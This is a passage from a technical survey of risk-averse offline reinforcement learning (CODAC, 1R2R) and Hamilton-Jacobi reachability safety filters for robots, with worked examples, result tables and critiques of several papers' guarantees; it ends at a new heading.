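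The theorem also gives an upper limit on the true quantiles, to show that the bound is tight, but the printed formula appears to have a sign error. It uses the shift minus Δ, which would imply that every prediction is exact when the shift equals Δ, however little data there is. The term should probably be the shift plus Δ, because sampling error can go in either direction.

In practice, CODAC trains a neural network with the asymmetric quantile loss. Apart from some smoothing, a penalty of wk in a single update then changes which quantile the network predicts, instead of subtracting a fixed amount from the prediction. With wk = 0.05, the prediction for the 10% quantile settles at the target's 5% quantile. If wk is above 0.1, the loss for that quantile has no minimum and the prediction keeps falling. The lowest quantiles, which determine CVaR, are therefore the most sensitive to w.

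CODAC's critic did underestimate returns in the 2021 tests. On a walking task, it predicted an average return of 56 when the actual average was 240. With recordings of mixed quality, it predicted 98 when the actual average was 127.

### Testing the two ingredients

Risky PointMass is a small navigation task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal near one corner. Each step inside a risky disc in the middle has a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty. Risky Ant poses a similar problem for a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings for both tasks came from an agent that was still learning to maximise average return. A violation here is a time step inside the risky region, and the table gives the total over 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

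| Method | Objective | PointMass: average return / CVaR at 10% / violations | Ant: average return / CVaR at 10% / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC | CVaR at 10% | −6.05 / −14.73 / 0 | −456 / −687 / 347.8 |
| CODAC | Average return | −8.60 / −51.96 / 108.3 | −433 / −847 / 936.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Average return | −7.51 / −43.44 / 93.4 | −968 / −1,887 / 1,854.3 |
| ORAAC | CVaR at 10% | −10.67 / −64.12 / 138.7 | −788 / −1,247 / 1,196 |

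Both risk-neutral methods entered the disc despite being conservative about unfamiliar actions, because the recordings contained many trips through it. Changing CODAC's objective to CVaR eliminated violations on PointMass, even though the agent that made the recordings had not learned to go around the disc. On Ant, the same change cut violations by 63%, but the robot still spent about 3.5 steps per episode in the risky region.

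PointMass is not a pure test of risk aversion. The average penalty for a step inside the disc is 5 points, so the risk-neutral version of CODAC lost about 5.4 points per episode to penalties. Going around the disc would have reduced its return by only about 2.9 points. An agent with accurate predictions would have avoided the disc even if it maximized only its average return, so the CVaR objective was probably also compensating for penalties that the critic had underestimated.

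The table does not include a version of CODAC that uses the CVaR objective without the conservative penalty. The best evidence that the penalty matters comes from three ordinary benchmark tasks, where the agent maximised average return. Removing the penalty cut its scores from 94–112 to 6–26, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

Maximising CVaR can lower it. On Walker2d-Medium, a walking task with random penalties, CODAC achieved a CVaR of 1,159 when it maximised average return and 902 when it maximised CVaR. Its average return also fell, from 1,537 to 1,121. Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier and make training unstable. The CVaR objective gave the better CVaR on five of nine such datasets, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

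The designer also has to set the penalty. The working version adjusts w during training, but the settings that control this adjustment need tuning. Ma and colleagues did this by running trained policies in the simulator. On a real robot, those trials would risk the accidents that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### When only the average matters

The tail of the outcome distribution is of little interest in factory scheduling. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) presents a method for assigning jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The method uses a quantile critic but applies the conservative penalty only to the average of the quantiles, because the goal is risk-neutral.

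This makes no difference in CODAC's table-based formula, since averaging the penalty over all quantile levels gives a penalty on the average. In the working versions, however, CODAC lowers the predictions at each level for the actions with the highest predictions at that level, while the scheduling method lowers them for the actions with the highest average prediction.

The penalty mattered little for scheduling. Van Remmerden and colleagues measured how far each schedule's finishing time exceeded the best known one. Removing the penalty increased this excess by a relative 0.7% to 4.9%, depending on the size of the training problems. In one test, the excess rose from 11.19% to 11.49%. On the smallest problems, doubling the penalty did slightly more harm than removing it.

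The difference from CODAC's benchmark results probably comes from the data. The schedules in these recordings were random, so they covered many of the alternatives at each decision and left few actions whose outcomes the critic had to estimate without data. Nobody would collect data by having a robot act randomly near a staircase, because it could fall.

### Risk aversion over several learned models

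A tail objective can work offline without a separate penalty if the distribution it uses reflects the agent's lack of knowledge. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) does this with an ensemble of learned models. Its algorithm, 1R2R, starts short simulated trajectories from recorded states. At each step it samples several possible next states from the ensemble, ranks them by the critic's value and continues from one of the worst. With ten samples and α = 20%, it picks one of the two lowest at random. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on these pessimistic trajectories and the recorded data.

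The spread of the samples reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A, and the centres of those curves are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E. If the value V of the next state changes by K per unit of distance, the formula for the CVaR of a bell curve becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-|K|\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

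where μ₀ is the average prediction. In the earlier example of five networks that predict the robot's stopping distance from the stairs, if each centimetre is worth one point, the reduction at α = 10% is about 26 points when the networks agree and 46 when they disagree. One rule therefore penalises both a slippery floor and a floor the robot has never driven on.

The formula also has the weakness that the two uncertainties combine as squares, so the larger one can hide the smaller. If wheel slip already gives a standard deviation of 15 cm, a disagreement of 5 cm between the models increases the reduction by only 5%. Moderate model uncertainty would therefore have little effect on the agent on a slippery floor. Rigter and colleagues suggest, as future work, risk measures that weight the two uncertainties separately.

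1R2R was tested in 2022 on two tasks with random outcomes: exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Currency: average / CVaR at 10% | HIV: average / CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 / 64.0 | 73.5 / 53.9 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 / 31.4 | 56.7 / 41.2 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 / 61.3 | 64.3 / 47.3 |
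| CODAC | 74.0 / 67.6 | 59.9 / 26.7 |
| ORAAC | 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 0.5 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the CVaR but reduced the average return by about a fifth. In the HIV task it improved both, which suggests that it also steered the policy away from model errors. The ensemble made little difference in the currency task, where the recorded data came from a random policy. On standard robot tasks without randomness, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made training unstable on some datasets.

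1R2R did worse on recordings that mixed medium and expert behaviour. When strong random forces pushed a simulated walking robot, 1R2R trained on such data had a CVaR of 10.8, compared with 26.7 for CODAC and 60.2 for a simple method that stays close to the recorded actions.

Because 1R2R applies its risk measure at every step, it optimises a form of iterated CVaR, which can be excessively pessimistic. Rigter and colleagues, however, evaluated it on the CVaR of whole episodes. They also chose its risk level by testing policies in the simulated environments, so it has the same tuning problem as CODAC. Its models predict a single bell curve for the next state, which cannot represent a driver who will either yield or accelerate. Choosing among the worst samples can make an outcome at most 1/α times as likely as the models predict. At α = 10%, a fall with a predicted chance of zero still never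 appears, and one with a predicted chance of 1 in 10,000 per step appears in at most 1 in 1,000 simulated steps.

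## Computing the states from which failure can always be avoided

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability relies on a limit that engineers set on the error in their model of the robot, rather than on an estimate of how likely an accident is.

### From a braking distance to a game

Suppose a cart rolls towards a staircase at 4 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop. If a slope or a damp floor could reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the cart may need up to 4²/(2 × 1.5) = 5.33 m. From 5 m away it will probably stop in time, but this isn't guaranteed.

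For a cart at distance y from the edge, moving towards it at speed v, the distance left after a worst-case stop is

$$V=y-\frac{v^2}{2\times 1.5}.$$

This is the safety value. For a cart rolling toward the edge at 4 m/s, it is 0.67 m if the cart is 6 m from the edge and −0.33 m if it is 5 m away. If the cart is standing still or rolling away, it is already at its closest point, so V = y.

The range of possible errors, called the disturbance bound, strongly affects how much distance the cart needs to stop. If the brakes could lose 1 m/s² of deceleration, the cart would need 8 m. If they could lose 1.5 m/s², it would need 16 m, and if they could lose 2 m/s², no distance would be enough.

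Most robots have no such formula, because they can steer as well as brake and the worst error may change from moment to moment. Reachability analysis therefore treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance:

$$V(x)=\inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ l(x_t).$$

The margin l is the signed distance from a state to the forbidden region, negative inside it. The state after t seconds is x_t, u is the controller's sequence of actions, and β is a rule that sets the error at each moment. Read from right to left, the formula takes the smallest margin along a trajectory, maximizes it over the actions, and then minimizes the result over the errors.

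Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that this order gives the disturbance an advantage, because it can depend on the controller's present action, though not on future ones. For each action a robot takes, a guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust of wind, even though wind does not react to the robot's motors.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality

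Nobody can check every trajectory, so the computer works backwards in time from a final moment T. Let V(x,t) be the smallest margin between time t and T. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality,

$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d\in B(x)}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,$$

with V(x,T) = l(x) at the end. The function f gives the rate at which the state changes under action u and error d, and B(x) is the disturbance bound at state x.

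The first term, l − V, cannot be negative, because the smallest margin over a period is never larger than the margin at its start. The second term is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves, given the best action and the worst error. At least one of the two terms must be zero. If the margin is at its smallest now, V equals l and the first term is zero. If the smallest margin is still ahead, V stays constant under the best action and the worst error, so the second term is zero.

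When the cart is moving at 4 m/s, its forward motion lowers V by 4 m each second, and each 1 m/s² of braking raises V by 2.67 m per second. With the worst-case braking of 1.5 m/s², the two effects cancel, so the inequality holds. If the brakes work perfectly, V rises by 1.33 m per second, and the cart stops further from the edge than the worst-case calculation predicts.

As the period gets longer, V stops changing inside the region where the robot can stay safe, so V no longer depends on time, only on the state.

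### The safe set and the safety override

The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. From any of them, the controller can avoid the forbidden region forever against every disturbance within the bound. The best action in the inequality, u*(x), is the one that achieves this. Fisac and colleagues combine it with a learning agent by a simple rule, the safety override:

$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}\text{the learner's choice} & \text{if } V(x)>0,\\ u^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

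A robot's state changes continuously, so it cannot leave the safe set without crossing the boundary, and a safe action there is enough to keep it inside. The learner can therefore use any algorithm, even if its current policy is bad. At the boundary, any action that stops V from falling would keep the robot inside, but Fisac and colleagues always impose u* because it gives the largest predicted increase in V, which leaves some room for error if the model is wrong.

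The proof also assumes that the controller can react at the exact moment the robot reaches the boundary. A cart moving at 4 m/s that chooses an action ten times a second travels 40 cm between decisions, so a practical override has to act before V reaches zero.

### Estimating the disturbance bound from data

A wide bound on the model's error d shrinks the safe set and restricts what the learner can do, while a bound that is too narrow invalidates the guarantee. Fisac and colleagues start with a cautious bound and refine it during operation. They subtract the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration to get a sample of d at the current state.

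A Gaussian process then estimates the error at all other states. It assumes that similar states have similar errors, and for each state it gives a mean and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and larger elsewhere. With a single error component, the disturbance bound is the interval

$$B(x)=\big[\,\bar d(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\ \ \bar d(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\,\big],$$

where d̄ is the estimated mean error and z sets the probability p that the interval contains the true error. For p = 95%, z is 1.96. If the error has three independent components, each interval needs a probability of 98.3% for all three to hold together with probability 95%.

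The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that all 25 lay within their intervals would be only 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are similar, so the real figure is higher, but the safe set as a whole still isn't guaranteed to be 95% reliable.

### Why one reliable level set is enough

Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only needs to hold on one level set of V, which is the set of all states that share a safety value V = m, with m at least zero. If the bound contains the true error at every state on that level set, the safe policy keeps the robot in the region V ≥ m forever, because the robot would have to cross the level set to leave, and the safe action can stop V from falling there.

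For the cart, the level set V = 1 contains every combination of distance and speed from which it would stop 1 m from the edge in the worst case. Even if an oil patch made the model badly wrong in the last metre before the stairs, the cart would still be safe as long as the override acted at V = 1 rather than V = 0 and the brakes performed within the bound at every state with V = 1.

It is hard to know which level set to trust. Fisac and colleagues propose two checks. Both update the Gaussian process with new measurements while the old safe set is still in use, which matters because computing a new one can take seconds or minutes.

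The global check calculates the probability that at least one level set between V = 0 and the robot's current value is reliable at every point. If this probability falls to a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over, and the robot then stays safe forever with at least that probability. A level set contains infinitely many states, but the numerical methods available at the time could handle the joint probability of only about 25 points. A simpler version of the check evaluates one level set at a time, using 25 points for each. That may be enough for a problem with two state variables, where the level set is a curve, but with six variables the level set has five dimensions, and even two points per dimension would require 32 points.

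The local check looks only at the robot's current state. It calculates

$$\lambda(x)=P\big(d(x)\in B(x)\ \big|\ \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

and imposes the safe action if λ falls below a threshold λ₀. (This λ is a confidence, unrelated to the multiplier in constrained planning.) Suppose the bound came from a 95% interval, and new measurements move the estimated error by one standard deviation without changing its spread. Then λ falls from 95% to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations brings it down to 48%.

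This takes a single evaluation of a bell curve, which is fast enough for a flying robot. The guarantee is much weaker, though. The safe action keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least λ, but this does not limit the chance of a crash over a whole flight. A threshold close to p makes the override react to small deviations, while a low threshold lets the model become quite unreliable before the override acts.

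### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on real quadrotors in experiments first reported in 2017. The safety model had only two states, altitude and vertical speed, with motor thrust as the control. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level. The forbidden regions were the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. The team measured the effect of thrust by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale, and treated everything else as model error.

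In the first flight, a quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. Its learning controller started in mid-air with every parameter at zero, so the vehicle immediately went into free fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the override commanded full thrust and the quadrotor stopped just above the floor. It stayed near the boundary for a while, with control switching between the learner and the override. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following its target. By then the override acted only during steep descents.

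This flight used a fixed error bound of ±1.5 m/s², with no confidence check. It shows that the override can protect a robot from a completely untrained policy, but also that protection slows learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own actions and could not observe them while the override was in control.

The second flight began with a hand-tuned controller and the same bound, but the quadrotor recalculated its safe set as data came in. After 10 seconds of data, it computed a much larger safe set in about 2 seconds. This set was too large because the Gaussian process had too little data to give an accurate bound. The vehicle soon measured errors close to the edge of the new bound, confidence in the bound fell, and the override repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size. The quadrotor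 then resumed following its target, with no further interventions due to low confidence.

The learned bound eventually produced a safe set larger than the initial one, which gave the robot more freedom. The whole flight stayed inside this final set, including the part before the computer had calculated it. An earlier safe set, also based on the learned bound, would have been dangerous without the confidence check.

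For the third test, the team used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan near the floor. It blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the vehicle came down. The on-board controller used some of the motors' power to keep the vehicle level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed above the disturbed air for the rest of the flight, although its target path led back down. Both flights used the same safe set and override, so the difference is good evidence for the check. However, the test was favourable because the fan's effect increased gradually, which gave the quadrotor much more warning than an abrupt change at some height would have.

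The theory does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes the model's error is fixed for each state, and switching on a fan changes that error. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) repeated the fan test in simulation and let the quadrotor recalculate its safe set afterwards. While collecting data, the quadrotor stayed within a smaller level set where the old bound still held. The new calculation showed that the simulated wind pushed the vehicle upwards, away from the floor, so it could safely fly low again, whereas in the original test it had to give up the lower part of its task.

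### The cost of a grid

The standard method stores V on a grid that covers all combinations of the state variables. Each extra variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per point, the numbers are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

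The two-state quadrotor model is an easy case for grid methods. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit of grids at roughly five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems.

Those times are already out of date for the smallest problems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that re-solves a three-state collision problem 112 times a second, with 51 points per variable. It solves a four-state problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. At these speeds, a robot could update its safe set at every control step instead of relying on one computed before, say, the wind changed. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested the solver as a safety override under changing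 conditions.

The growth with each variable is the same as before. Raising the four-state grid from 31 to 51 points per variable increases the time from 16 to 222 milliseconds. Coarse grids are less safe, because 31 points across a 10 m room are 33 cm apart, which is a lot next to an open staircase. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for systems with more than four states.

### Splitting the problem into smaller ones

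Many robots have variables that affect each other only weakly. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, use this to replace one large grid with several small ones. Their simplest example is a car that moves at constant speed v and can only steer:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\omega.$$

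The position (x, y) and heading θ make up three state variables. The changes in x and y both depend on the heading, but neither depends on the other coordinate. The problem therefore splits into two parts, (x, θ) and (y, θ), which share the heading and the steering rate ω.

To hit a square obstacle, the car's x and y must both be within the square at the same moment, so keeping either one outside avoids a collision. The states from which the car cannot avoid being in the square at a given moment are therefore those from which it can keep neither x nor y outside at that moment. Chen and colleagues prove that combining the x and y parts in this way is exact. With 251 points per variable, the direct calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds.

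The same idea reduces a six-state acrobatic quadrotor to two four-state problems. A ten-state quadrotor that stays nearly level splits into parts with four, four and two states. At 100 points per variable, this split reduces the grid from 10²⁰ points to about 200 million.

Whether the split is valid depends on the shape of the forbidden region. A robot in the corner of a room fails if it hits either of two walls. One part of the problem may be safe if the robot turns left, and the other if it turns right. Each part then looks safe on its own, but the robot can't turn both ways. Chen and colleagues leave this case out unless the parts have separate controls, as in the ten-state quadrotor. When the parts share a disturbance, the split calculation can label some safe states unsafe, which reduces performance but not safety.

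Safety also requires avoiding the obstacle at every moment, whereas the exact result for the car concerns one moment at a time. Chen and colleagues combine the unsafe states for all moments and state that the combined set is complete as long as there are some unsafe states for each moment. That condition is not sufficient. Suppose a cart cannot stop and can only choose a speed between 1 and 2 m/s, so it must cross a forbidden strip 10 cm wide that starts 1 m ahead. At 2 m/s it has left the strip after 0.55 seconds, but at 1 m/s it takes a second to get there, so there is no single moment at which every speed puts it on the strip. The combined set therefore omits the cart's starting state, and the calculation treats that state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. Adding a second forbidden area elsewhere, in which the cart would be stuck, would satisfy the paper's condition, but the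 starting state would still be missing.

Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a problem by treating some state variables as disturbances. These preserve the guarantee but make the safe set smaller. For linear systems, a formula gives V at a single state without a grid. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) splits tasks instead of states, such as the task of reaching several targets while avoiding obstacles. It shows that one exact method for a single player also works against a disturbance, but only under an added monotonicity assumption, and gives an example where the method fails without it. Neural networks can replace the grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test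 problems with up to 80 dimensions.

Herbert and colleagues combined splitting with two other ways to reduce computation time. When the disturbance bound changes, their method starts from the previous safe set, and it finds a rough answer on a coarse grid before refining it. For the ten-state quadrotor, updating the safe set took 3.1 hours with splitting alone, 22 minutes when the method also started from the previous set, and 2 minutes with all three techniques. In a full simulation, which ran other software on the same computer, an update took 3.4 minutes on average. The quadrotor stayed in a reduced safe region during each update, so the method is better suited to wind that changes once and then stays steady than to wind that changes every few seconds.

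### What the guarantee depends on

The most important condition is that the true model error lies within the disturbance bound, at least on the level set where the override acts. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) tested a learned model in place of the engineers' equations. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks and set the bound at three standard deviations of the networks' predictions. The bound varied with the action, which makes sense for a robot with uncertain brakes, because an error in the brakes' strength has no effect while they are off.

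In a simulated task, a pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training examples, the safe set computed from the ensemble's bound lay entirely inside the true safe set. A calculation that treated the average prediction as exact included unsafe states. A third method used a single error bound for all states, wide enough to cover 95% of the errors in a test sample. Its safe set was empty, so the learner could not have acted in any state.

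Wang and colleagues then tested a small wheeled robot carrying a load. They trained the networks on 120 drives of about 5 seconds each. When the calculation ignored model error, the robot left its permitted area from both starting points they tried, even under the supposedly safe controller. The controller that allowed for error kept the robot inside when it started from two nearby points. A standard three-state car model also failed because it did not account for the load.

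These results strongly support including model error, but they don't prove that the ensemble's bound was correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the real errors. The reachability computation is rigorous, but it relies on this unproven bound. The Gaussian process has a similar weakness, since its intervals depend on assumptions about how smoothly the error varies.

The computed boundary also depends on the numerical method. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a four-state pursuit problem. With each program's default settings, the new solver's unsafe region was about 7% smaller, mainly because the two treated the edges of the grid differently. With the same settings, the difference was at most 0.6%. Even changing the precision of the arithmetic moved up to 0.1% of the cells across the boundary, so Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin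 band around it as uncertain.

Fisac and colleagues also assume that the robot knows its full state, which in their experiments came from a motion-capture system. Errors in measured position would require an extra margin. The calculation covers random disturbances only up to the bound, so a stronger gust can still cause a crash. It also requires the locations of the forbidden regions. In a laboratory these are the floor and ceiling, which don't move, but a delivery robot may meet a staircase that is not on its map.

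## Reachability in places the robot has not yet seen

A delivery robot can have an accurate model of its brakes and steering but lack information about where the staircase is. Bajcsy and colleagues address the case where the robot's motion is known within a bound and the obstacles do not move, but the robot detects them only as it drives. Their method treats any space as an obstacle until the sensors show that it is free.

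### Driving inside the known free space

The robot starts in a small region that is known to be free. The computer marks everything outside it as forbidden and calculates the safety value V and the safe set. Any planner can drive the robot inside this set, and the safety override acts at the boundary. As the sensors reveal more free space, the computer adds it to the map and calculates a larger safe set.

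The robot must therefore be able to stop before the edge of the map, just as it must before the edge of a staircase. If the cart's brakes can slow it at 1.5 m/s² in the worst case and its sensor sees 3 m ahead, it must always be able to stop within 3 m, which limits its speed to √(2 × 1.5 × 3) = 3 m/s. Going twice as fast would require a sensor with four times the range.

### Why an old safe set stays valid

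The robot keeps moving while the computer calculates a new safe set, and it can use the old set for as long as it needs to. The old set is too small, but it is still safe. Space already observed to be free remains free, so any manoeuvre that stays within it still works, and the old set therefore lies inside the new one. By contrast, an outdated safe set can be dangerous when the wind changes.

A slow calculation therefore limits speed without reducing safety. Suppose each calculation takes one second and the next begins as soon as it ends. The safe set in use may then reflect a view that is two seconds old, and a cart that sees 3 m ahead can sustain only about 1.2 m/s before the override brakes. If each calculation takes 50 seconds, the limit is 3 cm/s.

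### Updating only the cells that change

The standard calculation gives every grid cell a starting value equal to its margin l, the distance to the forbidden region, and updates all the cells until their values stop changing. Bajcsy and colleagues reuse the previous solution instead:

$$V_{\text{start}}(x)=\begin{cases} l_{\text{new}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ has become free since the last calculation,}\\ V_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

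This is called a warm start. Their local update also avoids recalculating most of the grid:

1. List the cells that have become free, together with their neighbours, and give them the starting values above.
2. Update the listed cells over one short time step, using the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality.
3. Remove the cells whose values did not change, and add the neighbours of those that remain. The neighbours matter because the slope of V at a cell depends on the values around it.
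4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Suppose the cart's sensor extends the known space from 6 m to 8 m ahead. A newly free cell 1 m before the new edge starts with a value of 1 m. At 4 m/s the cart needs 5.33 m to stop, so the update lowers the cell's value at that speed to −4.33 m. A cell 5 m before the old edge had a value of −0.33 m at the same speed, and can now rise to 1.67 m. Because some values start too high, the robot has to keep using the old safe set until the update finishes.

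The new safe set may leave out some safe states, but it never includes unsafe ones. The old values never exceed the old margins, and a larger free space can only increase the margins, so no starting value exceeds the new margin. The standard calculation starts from the new margins, and each update step preserves order, so a lower start cannot lead to a higher result.

A smaller set is useful only if the override can keep the robot inside it. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) proves that the override can do this once the values have stopped changing. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that a warm start gives the exact answer for many common problems.

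These proofs do not cover every shortcut a program might take. Bajcsy and colleagues describe removing cells whose values have not changed "significantly". A program that treats small changes as insignificant could remove a cell while its value is still slowly falling, leaving that value slightly too high.

### A car with two sensors and two planners

The main example in the 2019 paper is a simulated car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Its speed is between 0.1 and 1 m/s, it can turn at up to 1 radian per second, and a disturbance can add up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. The car cannot stop, so it stays safe by turning within the known free space. But it can change speed instantly, so it has no braking distance, which makes the problem easier than the cart's.

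The car started with 1.5 m of known free space around it and had to reach a goal about 6.5 m away, with an unknown obstacle in the area. One version had a laser scanner (LiDAR) that saw 3 m in every direction, and the other had a camera with a 20 m range but only a 60-degree field of view. Each version used two planners, one that searches a tree of random paths and one that fits smooth curves (splines). The table gives the average time to update the safe set and the share of states that the local update was too cautious about.

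| Sensor and planner | Full calculation | Warm start, whole grid | Local update | Over-cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random tree | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.52% |
| Camera, splines | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.51% |
| LiDAR, random tree | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.29% |
| LiDAR, splines | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.24% |

The local update was 19 to 77 times faster than the full calculation and lost very little of the safe set. The car reached its goal without a collision in every combination. The override acted more often with the camera, because the camera's narrow view left more unexplored space around the car.

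Full recalculation is now practical on graphics processors for problems this small, as Weekly and Bayen's solver shows. In *SCRAMPPI*, Srirangam, Jung and colleagues (2026) also treat unseen space as occupied, but they require the robot to be able to reach a refuge, such as a hiding place, within a set time. Recalculating their three-state problem on a grid of 640,000 points took 0.055 seconds on average. This is only loosely comparable with the 2019 work, because their calculation covers only the next 1.4 seconds. A five-state version took 9.7 seconds, so shortcuts still matter for larger problems.

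In simulations without disturbances, their robot reached its goal on all 100 cluttered maps, compared with 97 for a method that searched for escape routes by random sampling and 88 for a planner with no escape requirement. A real wheeled robot reached its goal on all 20 ordinary trips, and on 20 others it reached a hiding place within 1.6 seconds of an operator's signal.

### A learned planner that steers by camera

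Bajcsy and colleagues also put their safety layer around a planner that uses a neural network to choose the robot's next position from a camera image. The safety calculation used a four-state car model with a maximum acceleration of 0.4 m/s² and a maximum turn rate of 1.1 radians per second. Unlike the calculation for the three-state car, this one has to allow for braking.

In a simulation built from scans of real buildings, the planner alone drove the robot through a narrow hallway and into a door. With the safety layer, the robot turned on the spot near the doorway until it had seen more of the room, and then drove through. In the hardware test, a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, had to cross a cluttered room. The planner alone drove it into a chair. With the safety layer overriding the planner, the robot steered away from the chair and reached the goal.

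The paper shows one TurtleBot run with the safety layer and one without, so the test shows that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it fails. The test was also easier than a real delivery because the team had mapped the room beforehand and revealed only the part of the map within the camera's view. This avoided the delays and errors of mapping while driving. The paper's four-state model has no disturbance term, so the safe set made no allowance for errors in the robot's motion.

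### When the surroundings change

The guarantee assumes that free space stays free. If someone leaves a box in a corridor the robot has already mapped, the old safe set may include states from which a collision is now unavoidable. Srirangam and colleagues state explicitly that when free space disappears, the old solution no longer justifies continuing.

One response is to correct the safe set quickly. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) introduced HJ-Patch, which updates only potentially unsafe states near the boundary of the safe set. In simulation, this was 10 to 100 times faster than updating the whole grid. HJ-Patch can only lower values, so it can remove states that a new obstacle has made unsafe but cannot extend the safe set into newly seen space. Tonkens and colleagues use it alongside RefineCBF, a slower method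 that can also extend the set.

In their simulation, a ground robot with a limited-range LiDAR updated its safe set only when it detected an obstacle. With HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, the robot avoided collisions in nine of ten runs, whereas full recalculation was too slow and led to collisions. They then tested RefineCBF on a real quadcopter, with a second obstacle hidden behind the first. The quadcopter updated its safe set in less than two seconds and avoided the hidden obstacle in all ten trials. Without updates from new observations, it hit the obstacle every time.

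The quadcopter treated unseen space as free, which is the opposite of the 2019 rule. This allows faster flight, but a slow calculation now makes the flight less safe rather than slower. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge that safety isn't guaranteed while the safe set is changing, because a newly detected obstacle may have made the robot's current state unsafe. Their hardware tests also relied on motion capture and simulated sensing.

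Another response is to replace the calculation with a neural network that predicts V from the latest sensor reading. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, trained such a network on reachability solutions for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles. Its inputs include a LiDAR scan and a disturbance bound estimated from the robot's recent motion. They tested it on a four-legged robot in an obstacle course, with ten runs for each of five controllers. Collisions fell from 31 to 1 in 50 runs on a normal floor, and from 48 to 9 on a floor with a slippery section. In a separate demonstration, the robot slowed from about 2 m/s and avoided a box that someone suddenly placed in front of it.

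The remaining collisions matter because the method no longer has the 2019 guarantee. Lin and colleagues explain that the true disturbance can exceed the estimated bound, the estimate lags behind changes in the floor, and the network makes errors. Training also used the complete obstacle layout to calculate V, while the network received only a scan. So where obstacles hide part of the scene, the network learns what is typical of the training layouts rather than the worst case.

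*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* ensures that the predicted safe set never includes a detected obstacle. V never exceeds the current margin, so the network learns only a nonnegative amount to subtract from that margin. The predicted safe set can still include states from which the robot cannot stop in time.

The dissertation extends this to moving obstacles, using either predictions of their motion or limits on how they can move. Predictions allow more efficient routes but fail if a person does something unexpected. Planning for every possible movement avoids that problem, but in a dense crowd it can leave the robot with no permitted way forward.

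### When the map or the position is wrong

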